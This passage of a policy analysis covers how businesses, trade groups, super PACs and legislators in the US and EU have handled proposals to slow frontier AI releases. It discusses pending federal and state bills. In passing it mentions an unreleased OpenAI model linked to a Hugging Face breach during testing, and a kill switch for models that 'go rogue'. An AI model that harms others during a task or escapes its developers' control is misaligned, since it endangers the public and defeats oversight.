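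General support often weakens when a specific bill appears. Philip Morris's support lasted, as it backed successive tobacco bills for about five years until one passed. AI developers have been less steady. Their leaders all endorsed pacing, but The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that the companies disagree over a Massachusetts bill that would require large developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months.

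Anthropic's draft of a federal AI bill leaked in October 2026. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* explains that a judge could suspend a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic had said in June that Congress should override state laws only in exchange for a federal regime at least as strong as the toughest measures in its own proposals. The New York assemblyman Alex Bores, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, said the draft did not meet that standard. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but found its rule-making and emergency shutdown powers weaker than those in a House bill from the summer.

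Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the casualty threshold came from California law and that the ideas about pacing were too new to include. He promised to revise the section on state laws, according to *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic also had some reason to fear giving officials broad discretion, because federal export restrictions in June had cut off access to two of its models for more than two weeks. Amodei's November outline is stronger than the draft, but Anthropic has not yet had to take a position on a bill based on it.

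### Judging the rule separately

Sacks thinks Anthropic's rules are too strict, while Bullock and Calvin think its draft was too lenient. Self-interest could explain either, since a strict rule might burden competitors and a lenient federal one might shield Anthropic from state regulation. We therefore can't conclude much from an accusation of self-interest without examining the rule itself.

Sacks partly agrees. On a podcast in March 2026, he allowed that Anthropic might have ideological motives, but said its proposals were a form of capture "regardless", because they would create barriers that newcomers could not overcome (quoted in MRC Free Speech America, 2026). That is a better argument than one about motives, but it covers only the harm to competition. The economist Sam Peltzman, a sympathetic critic of Stigler, points out that even rules that improve health or safety on balance can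 favour large firms. His examples in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) are drug approval, which established companies can afford more easily than small innovators, and the bank reforms of 2010, which led many small banks to close.

Suppose an AI safety rule costs six companies $10 million each a year and, by discouraging new competitors, costs customers another $40 million a year in higher prices. At a total of $100 million a year, the rule is worthwhile if it cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster by more than one percentage point. This is true whether its supporters fear a disaster, want to profit from the rule, or both.

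Motives matter more when legislators have to rely on a company's word, for instance about how dangerous its unreleased models are or how much an audit would cost. Legislators can also use motives to decide which clauses to read most closely. In Anthropic's case, those are the computing threshold, the choice of evaluator and the list of state laws that a bill would override. Opponents of regulation deserve the same scrutiny, since start-up investors gain when start-ups face fewer rules.

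## What other businesses and trade associations want

Businesses other than start-up investors also have money at stake in how fast frontier models are released. They use the models, build products on them, develop smaller competing models, supply the chips and data centres, or insure companies that rely on the models. A slower schedule would help some of these businesses and hurt others, and it could both help and hurt the same company.

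### What slower releases would cost or save

| Business | Possible cost | Possible saving |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that use AI | Better tools arrive later | Fewer rushed upgrades and fewer security incidents |
| Software firms that build on frontier models | New features arrive later | More time before a developer copies their product |
| Smaller model developers | A lasting gap, if the limit covers them too | Time to catch up, if it covers only the leaders |
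| Chip and data-centre suppliers | Lost orders, if the limit reaches training | Little |
| Insurers | Fewer premiums from new kinds of cover | Fewer losses that hit many customers at once |
| Investors | Later revenue from the companies they own | A smaller chance of a disaster that ruins those companies |

When a new model is delayed, a company that uses AI loses only the extra benefit the model would have provided over its current one. Suppose a bank saves $10 million a year with its current model and would save $13 million with the next. A six-month delay would cost it $1.5 million. If the bank spends $1 million retesting its systems each time it switches models, a slower schedule with one fewer switch would offset two-thirds of that loss.

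Large companies that buy AI have mostly asked for fewer obstacles to using it. In a 2025 letter that the EU AI Champions Initiative published, the heads of Airbus, Carrefour, Mercedes-Benz and dozens of other European companies complained to the European Commission that complex rules made it hard to deploy AI at scale. They did not discuss how fast developers should release new models.

Software firms disagree. Microsoft builds many of its products on OpenAI's models, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, is among the executives who back some kind of slowdown, according to NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026). But Perplexity, whose AI search service relies partly on other companies' models, told NPR that scepticism is warranted whenever a company asks for regulation "in a way that protects its market position".

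Smaller developers have the most specific complaint. David Bellamy works at the Institute of Foundation Models, which is backed by the United Arab Emirates. He estimates that its model is about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. He told NPR that in an industry-wide freeze, whoever has the strongest model today would dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to "a blanket, privately coordinated slowdown" for similar reasons.

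Both men described a limit that covers everyone. If Amodei's waiting period lasted 90 days and applied only to the leaders, a developer six months behind could close up to half the gap. Frosst's wording does not rule out such a public rule, but a developer that expected to cross the threshold soon would have less reason to welcome it.

Chip suppliers would lose most from a limit on training, because developers would need fewer chips. Delaying release alone would hurt them less, and extra safety testing also uses computing power. Nvidia, whose chief executive opposes shared limits, raised its federal lobbying spending from $640,000 in 2024 to about $6 million in 2025. For companies that build data centres, local voters are a more immediate obstacle. Voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in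 South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

### Cautious insurers and shareholders

Insurers have acted on their worries about AI. In late 2025 AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley asked American regulators to let them exclude some AI-related losses from business policies, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

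Insurers are concerned partly because a single model can fail for thousands of policyholders at once. If a faulty update cost 10,000 insured companies $100,000 each, their insurers would owe $1 billion for one accident. An exclusion protects the insurer without slowing any developer down. It may make customers more careful, since they would bear the losses themselves, but an insurer can exclude AI losses and still want AI to spread quickly. Axa's chief executive, Thomas Buberl, signed the European companies' letter.

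Shareholder proposals are similarly ambiguous. In 2024 the AFL-CIO asked Apple to report on its use of AI and any ethical guidelines it followed, and the proposal won 37.5 percent of the vote. Apple could have published such a report without delaying any products. Some of the most active investors want faster adoption. The venture capital firm General Catalyst leads the initiative behind the European letter, and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, another venture capital firm, help fund the largest American election campaign against strict AI rules.

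### What the trade associations oppose

Many of the objections that trade associations raise to AI bills concern differences between state laws or definitions so broad that they cover ordinary software. These objections have little to do with the pace of frontier releases, so a bill could avoid both problems and still slow frontier developers down.

The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, made all of these objections in October 2026, when the New York City Council was considering ten AI bills. One bill would have required third-party validation before anyone could market, sell or deploy an AI system. In testimony for the Chamber, Tomkowitz (2026) warned that the requirement could work as a pre-deployment approval system. The Chamber wanted to limit it to clearly defined high-risk uses and to replace approval with risk assessment and documentation.

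The Chamber directly opposed approval before release. One of its reasons was that the bill did not distinguish between levels of risk, and elsewhere in the testimony it contrasted routine business software with "frontier or high-impact AI systems". A bill that covered only frontier models would address that objection. The Chamber would probably still prefer documentation, which would let developers keep their release dates, over approval.

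The Chamber's other objections did not depend on how much a bill would slow developers. Tomkowitz objected to private lawsuits, to rewards for whistleblowers, and to definitions of "chatbot" and "AI model" that might cover customer-service tools. The Chamber supported emergency planning and protection for employees who report dangers in good faith. It also asked whether the city needed its own bills now that New York State had the RAISE Act, which regulates frontier developers. Ten months earlier, S&P Global (2025) had listed the Chamber among supporters of a moratorium on state and local AI rules. The two positions are consistent if the Chamber mainly wants fewer sets of rules.

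On costs, Jordan Crenshaw of the Chamber cites a projection that Colorado would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output because of its 2024 AI law. That law dealt with discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending, not with frontier releases. Even if the projection is right, it is weak evidence of what would happen if OpenAI released a model three months later.

The Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA), which represents software and data companies, led a coalition letter on the New York City bills. The letter is dated 5 October in *SIIA Led Coalition Letter on NYC Council AI Hearing*, from the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA). CCIA lobbies for companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. It has concentrated on state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*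 (2026) reports that CCIA asked Connecticut's governor in May 2026 to veto a broad AI law, warning of fragmented regulation, but he signed it.

### The $600 billion estimate

CCIA's best-known argument comes from its paper *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), which estimates how much the federal government would save through 2035 if a national law displaced state AI laws (federal preemption). The association's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, reasons that differing state laws slow AI adoption, and that faster adoption would make federal contractors cheaper and raise tax revenue by growing the economy.

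Wagener's estimate of $39 billion in contractor savings assumes that preemption would increase AI adoption by 20 percent and that workers who use AI are 15 percent more productive. Wagener multiplies these percentages to get a 3 percent gain, then applies it to $1.3 trillion of professional services over ten years.

The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Wagener uses a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise American output by 1.5 percent by 2035. He adds up the extra output for each year and assumes the government collects 17.3 percent of it.

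In this calculation, Wagener attributes all of AI's projected benefit to preemption. Penn Wharton forecast the effect of AI, so Wagener's result is correct only if AI would add nothing to the economy while state laws remained in force. This assumption also conflicts with the first part of the estimate, in which preemption raises adoption by just 20 percent. If preemption accounted for a fifth of the projected growth, the extra tax would be about $112 billion and the total about $151 billion, a quarter of the headline figure.

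Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) had arrived at less than half as much.

| | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain from using AI | 25% | 15% |
| Extra adoption due to preemption | 20% | 20% |
| Savings on federal contracts | $65 billion | $39 billion |
| Extra output over ten years | $1.2 trillion | $3.2 trillion |
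| Extra tax | $204 billion | $561 billion |
| Total | $269 billion | $600 billion |

The total rose because Wagener changed the forecast for the whole economy, even though he had become less optimistic about individual workers. Both versions include the costs of state laws but not any harm those laws prevent. The underlying point may still be sound, since complying with 50 different laws costs a company more than complying with one. A national law could set a single standard and also require frontier developers to wait.

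### What firms say when asked

Small firms' opinions reach legislators mainly through organisations that already have a position. The Chamber told the New York council that most of the state's small businesses are concerned about a "patchwork" of AI and privacy laws. The finding comes from the Chamber's own 2026 survey, and its testimony omits the number of firms and the question they answered. Few owners would want to comply with several laws when they could comply with one, so an owner could be concerned about a patchwork and still want a single strict law.

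In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Their answers don't show what firms want, because firms have to weigh lost sales and compliance costs. A useful survey of executives would ask separately about state laws, tests before release and a fixed delay for frontier models.

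### Lobbying

Lobbying disclosures show which subjects a company raised and how much it spent, but usually not which side it took. From July to September 2026, Nvidia spent $2.15 million on federal lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a record for the company. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) notes that these figures total $5.79 million, not the $7.5 million a watchdog group announced, and attributes the gap to different accounting methods. By the watchdog's count, the three companies' spending rose 61 percent in a year.

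Older technology companies still spend as much or more on lobbying. Apple spent $3.1 million in the same quarter, and Google regularly spends more than $3 million, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*.

OpenAI lobbied on safety oversight and on antitrust protection for companies that share information. Anthropic lobbied on child safety, export controls and who should pay for data centres' electricity. Nvidia's lobbying included 6G networks. *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the Financial Times linked the increase in the first half of the year to efforts to stop tougher regulation and to shape rules on data centres and model testing. Much of this money therefore has no clear connection with how fast companies release models.

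### Election money on both sides

Much more money went into the midterm elections of November 2026, mostly through super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on campaigns if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another major donor. Two former members of Congress founded Public First to counter it, and that group wants stronger safeguards. Meta set up its own super PAC to oppose state AI rules.

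Both sides of the debate over AI regulation spent money on the midterm elections, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for safer AI, complained in October that all the money was on the side of no regulation. Public First, on the pro-regulation side, spent more than $63 million by its own count, while Leading the Future, on the other side, spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. An independent tracker run by the writer Molly White counted only $79 million for all AI super PACs, but it covers only House and Senate races. It therefore leaves out spending such as the more than $2 million that Leading the Future put into the race for governor of Florida.

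Anthropic gave half of the $80 million that the nonprofit Public First Action had raised by September, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) adds that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending Anthropic's donation on elections. The condition has limited effect, because the donation can pay for the group's other work and free other donors' money for campaigns. Amodei also personally gave Public First $1 million.

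The two networks clashed most directly in a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Their combined spending was more than twice what Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent on federal lobbying over three months. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters did not nominate an opponent of regulation.

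The victory also hurt Leading the Future. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, said he would not give again. In the general election, both networks largely avoided close races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In the largest exception, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost.

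Counting winners exaggerates the influence of both groups. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates, of whom 41 won, and Public First backed 17, of whom 10 won. But many of Leading the Future's candidates held safe seats and had no particular record on AI. Some of the winners don't share its views. Byron Donalds, for example, whom it backed for governor of Florida, publicly supported state AI regulation.

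Leading the Future also needs fewer allies than Public First does. As its spokesman pointed out, an AI law needs 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block one. Public First has to help win a House majority and 60 Senate votes for a specific bill. The candidates it supports have promised stricter oversight, which doesn't necessarily mean releasing frontier models more slowly.

### How European companies got the rules delayed

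Businesses also sought a pause in regulation in Europe, and partly succeeded. The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, but its obligations start in stages. Rules for general-purpose AI models, which include frontier models, were due in August 2025. Rules for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, education or law enforcement, were due in August 2026, or August 2027 for those built into regulated products.

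On 3 July 2025, European business leaders asked the European Commission for a two-year "clock-stop" on both sets of obligations. Bloomberg Law's *ASML, Airbus, Mistral Ask EU to Delay Start of AI Act Rules* (2025) counted more than 45 organisations behind the letter, and the published list now has 58 signatories, including the French frontier developer Mistral but also the bank BNP Paribas, the airline Lufthansa and the board-game maker Ravensburger. They argued that the rules were unclear and overlapping, and that companies were still waiting for the guidelines and standards they needed to comply.

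The Commission refused at first, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*, and the rules for general-purpose models took effect in August as planned. But in November 2025 it proposed postponing the high-risk rules. Its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, said standards and guidelines had to be ready first and that the Commission was not backing down, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*.

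The European Parliament approved the change on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026)). National governments gave final approval on 29 June, and the new law took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have started. The rules will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and to those built into products from 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months.

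So the companies got half to two-thirds of the delay they wanted for high-risk uses, and none for general-purpose models. Legislators also tightened some rules. According to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, they banned AI systems that create nude images of real people and halved a six-month grace period for providers to make AI-generated content identifiable. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the change also gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

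It is hard to tell how much the letter contributed. Poland had suggested a pause at a meeting of ministers on 5 June 2025, a month before the letter, and the Czech Republic had called for a pause of at least two years, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. The companies' request fared best where it coincided with a practical problem: the standards were late, which gave officials a reason to delay even without pressure from industry.

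The delay also did not satisfy everyone who thinks the AI Act is too strict. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has only gained time, because the demanding requirements for high-risk systems remain.

Like advocates of pausing AI, the companies ask for time to prepare, but the two kinds of delay affect sales differently. When European standards were late, legislators postponed the rules, so companies could keep selling high-risk systems. If a law had already required approval before sale, the missing standards could have kept new systems off the market. Legislators who regulate frontier models before there is an agreed safety test will have to choose between these two outcomes.

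## From concern to law: how far legislators have gone

European legislators postponed rules they had already passed. The US Congress has not yet passed any rules for frontier AI, and the states that have passed some still let developers release their models on schedule.

A legislator's support can go through six steps: a public statement, sponsorship of a bill, committee approval, a vote of the full chamber, a governor's or president's signature, and enforcement. The first two are easy. By mid-September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 expires, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

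### Four federal proposals

Three detailed proposals were under discussion in early December 2026: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a draft SAFE AI Act from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The table compares them with the ban on superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want.

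| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft | Sanders–Casar ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (July text) | Developers of advanced models | Frontier developers | Developers of advanced AI |
| **What officials can delay or block** | Work that poses an imminent catastrophic risk (July text) | Every release, until approval | Internal use, release and the growth of capabilities | Advanced AI until safety rules exist; superintelligence for good |
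| **Who decides** | The Commerce Secretary; independent organisations assess | A Commerce regulator; independent organisations assess | The Commerce Secretary and a Commerce agency; government evaluators test | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence; Congress itself for the permanent ban |
| **Effect on state law** | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive | None reported |
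| **Sponsors** | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) |
| **Stage** | Revision outlined on 19 November; July version in committee | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft | Announced on 3 September; Sanders plans to revive it in January |

The MONITOR Act would require developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model, even a harmless one. Schiff introduced the bill a month before it was due to expire, and Targeted News Service carried his announcement.

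The revised FRONTIER Act would delay much less. It sets no binding safety standards, so a developer could publish its plans, go through an outside assessment and release its model on time unless the Commerce Secretary stepped in. Under the July version, the Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's work if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill's text (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Hugging Face breach did far less harm than that, so even an official who had seen it coming would have struggled to justify using this power.

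The SAFE AI Act does the most to limit the speed of AI development. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before both internal and external deployment, a requirement that would have covered the unreleased model behind the Hugging Face attack. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing agency, could require companies to specify and stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep humans overseeing the work. Hashim and his colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. How much the Act slowed development would depend heavily on how fast a rate of growth the agency accepted.

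The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), also describes an emergency power to stop dangerous models, civil penalties and freedom for states to go further. But Maloy, the only Republican among the three sponsors, more modestly says companies should show they have done their homework before their systems "go into wide use". That supports checks on release but doesn't commit her to limits on internal use or the pace of research. The sponsors were still asking for comments on the text, so those limits could be dropped.

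Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, although the Secretary's emergency power would start almost immediately. If Congress passed it in March 2027, the limits on speed would begin in September 2028. At the pace METR found at Anthropic, about twice the earlier rate, developers would make as much progress in those 18 months as they previously would have made in three years.

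Sanders and Casar's proposal would make developers of advanced AI stop work until regulators had set safety requirements, and would permanently ban building superintelligence. Offenders could face decades in prison, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. WLRN reports that the sponsors' summary defines superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance", or one capable enough to dominate humans. The Future of Life Institute's proposed prohibition covers only AI that outperforms all humans. Matching human performance is a lower threshold, and a regulator could argue that some existing models already meet it, depending on which tasks count. Common Dreams reported that Casar responded to Amodei's November outline by repeating that AI too powerful to control should be illegal.

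### Whether 10²⁶ operations still marks the frontier

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later substantial modification, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). If post-training counts as a substantial modification, a model that took 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations to pretrain and 0.3 × 10²⁶ to post-train would exceed the threshold.

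Anthropic said in December that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold now misses many frontier models. It probably still covers the largest companies, because a single model above the threshold makes its developer a frontier developer. With one such model, Anthropic would have to meet the company-wide duties, such as writing a plan for managing severe risks. But duties that attach to each frontier model would not apply to most of the Claude models it released this year.

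The problem will get worse if developers keep learning to train equally good models with less computing power. If they need only a third as much each year, matching a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 0.7 × 10²⁶ next year, and the bill would not cover the new model.

A test based on spending would help. The FRONTIER Act already uses spending on AI development to decide which frontier developers have the heaviest duties. If spending alone could bring a company under the law, more efficient training would not exempt it. A test based on what a model can do would match the danger more closely, but someone would have to run it before anyone knew whether the law applied.

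### Other bills in Congress

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). After an incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order could pay up to $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

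The bill would not have applied to the breach that prompted it, because OpenAI was testing a model it had not released. The bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. A system must also have earned at least $500 million in the previous year, so a new model might be exempt during its first months on sale, when people know least about it.

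The idea has some Republican support. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee until January, said in October that he favoured a kill switch for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). Lieu wants a vote before this Congress ends. If he has to start again in the next Congress, he will be in a better position to ask for one, because from January he will hold the fourth-highest post among House Democrats.

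The SAFE AI Act follows an earlier bipartisan attempt to make developers wait. In 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers above a set amount of computing power to submit their models for government testing before selling them (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Senate negotiators were discussing a legal duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, combined with an override of state laws. In October, Hashim and Irwin thought a deal was still a long way off on a reported bill from the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

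Other proposals would mainly produce information. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can develop their successors. Rep. Whitesides's office presents it as a direct response to "Pacing the Frontier", the letter from AI company employees. Like the letter, the bill would prepare for a slowdown without starting one. It is the clearest case of a bill that grew out of one of the calls for slowing down.

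In July 2026, the House Science Committee did approve eleven bills containing most of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Trahan wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that they leave out the safety rules for the largest models. Those rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists as awaiting action in the Energy and Commerce Committee. The Science Committee therefore approved only the parts of the package that would not slow frontier developers.

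In September 2026, Republicans blocked some senators' attempts to skip the committees and fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Senators usually try to fast-track a bill by asking for unanimous consent, which a single objection defeats, so the episode doesn't show how many senators would have voted against the bills.

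### What the states have enacted

State legislators have gone further than Congress and have twice passed bills that could have stopped a model's release. One was California's SB 1047, passed in 2024, which would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them and put safeguards in place before release, subject to outside audits. The state's Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) notes that the bill would also have prohibited releasing or using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

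Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. The legislature did not override the veto, and in 2025 it passed SB 53, which requires disclosure but omits SB 1047's prohibition. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found the same change in other states, where bills moved from liability towards transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

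New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The version legislators passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, she got legislators to agree to replace the ban with duties much like California's. In both states, most legislators were willing to bar the deployment of dangerous models, but the governor was not.

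Tam reports in *United States* that Illinois's law requires annual independent compliance audits from 2028, while New York's law takes effect in January 2027. If an auditor finds that a developer broke its own safety plan, the embarrassment or a fine might make the company more careful, but the audit itself does not delay a release.

Utah's HB 286 shows that even a disclosure bill can fail. The bill, from Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required large developers to publish safety plans, protect children who use their chatbots and report incidents within 15 days. A House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)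 reports that four months later Fiefia beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary with 69.5 percent of the vote. Many factors affect a local primary, but opposing the White House on AI evidently did not turn Republican voters against him.

The table shows the furthest stage each of the main measures had reached by early December 2026. None of those that could slow a frontier developer had become law.

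| Furthest step | Measure | What it could slow |
|---|---|---|
| Announced or in draft | Sanders–Casar ban, SAFE AI Act | Development and release |
| Introduced | MONITOR Act, FRONTIER Act, AI Kill Switch Act | Release, or the running of a dangerous system |
| Approved in committee | Eleven federal bills from the June package | Nothing at the frontier |
| Died in the state Senate | Utah's HB 286 | Nothing; it required disclosure |
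| Passed, then vetoed | California's SB 1047 | Release of models with unreasonable risks |
| Law, with duties still to start | New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's audits | Nothing; they require disclosure and audits |
| In force | California's SB 53 | Nothing; it requires disclosure |

State officials can also go to court. Lau and colleagues report that in September 2026 Florida was seeking a court order to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. If a judge agreed, the order would slow a frontier developer without a new law, but it would bind only OpenAI.

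### The vote of 99 to 1

In 2025 congressional Republicans tried to impose a ten-year freeze on enforcement of state AI laws. The House put the freeze into a large budget bill, because budget bills need only a simple majority in the Senate. But the Senate's Byrd rule requires everything in such a bill to mainly concern spending or revenue. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes how the Senate Commerce Committee got around this requirement by making broadband grants conditional on a state's compliance with the freeze.

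On 1 July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze, which governors and attorneys general from both parties had objected to. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who wanted to protect children and Tennessee's musicians, had negotiated a shorter version with Ted Cruz, the freeze's main sponsor, and then abandoned the deal. Even Cruz voted to remove the freeze once it was clearly going to lose, so not all 99 senators were firmly opposed to it.

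The vote also does not show that senators supported slowing AI. The freeze would have removed state rules without replacing them with a federal standard, and a senator could reject it out of concern for children, musicians or states' rights. The vote left states free to pass laws that slow AI, but so far they have not done so.

Attempts to limit state laws continued after the vote. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. Trahan and Obernolte's June draft proposed freezing state rules on AI development for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought the freeze would make it do more harm than good. More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive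 pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that progressives in Trahan's home state objected too.

Trahan gave way in stages. The July bill replaced the freeze with a bar on new state obligations in areas the federal law would cover, and her November revision keeps any state law that protects people more than the federal law would. The change lost the bill some support. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the July bill had three Democratic and three Republican sponsors, but that Obernolte has not signed on to the revision. Many Republicans and companies hoped to get an override of state laws in return for federal rules, so a bill that doesn't offer one has to win them over on safety alone.

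### What Trump opposes and what he already does

Trump sees the AI industry as critical to global competition and as an engine of the stock market, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The day after Amodei's September essay, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said that Congress could not rush AI legislation. A day later, Trump wrote that strong regulation would drive AI companies into bankruptcy and called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". Later that month, he signed the voluntary White House Accord with six companies.

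Yet his administration already reviews some models before release. Bullock writes that it became more interested in the risks after Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's hacking abilities in April 2026. An executive order then asked some companies to give the government 30 days' access to their frontier models before release, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. Companies can refuse, and those that agree may not lose any time, because they can hand over a model while their own staff are still testing it and keep using it internally.

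The administration has also used compulsion. In June, its export restrictions cut off access to two Anthropic models for more than two weeks, longer than any interruption caused by a state AI law. Bullock criticises the government for relying on legally questionable powers without due process. A statute could give companies deadlines and a right to challenge a refusal.

Hashim and his colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect turn the administration's current approach into law. That might make the bill easier for Trump to accept, but it might also make it harder, since a law would limit his current freedom to decide case by case which models to hold back.

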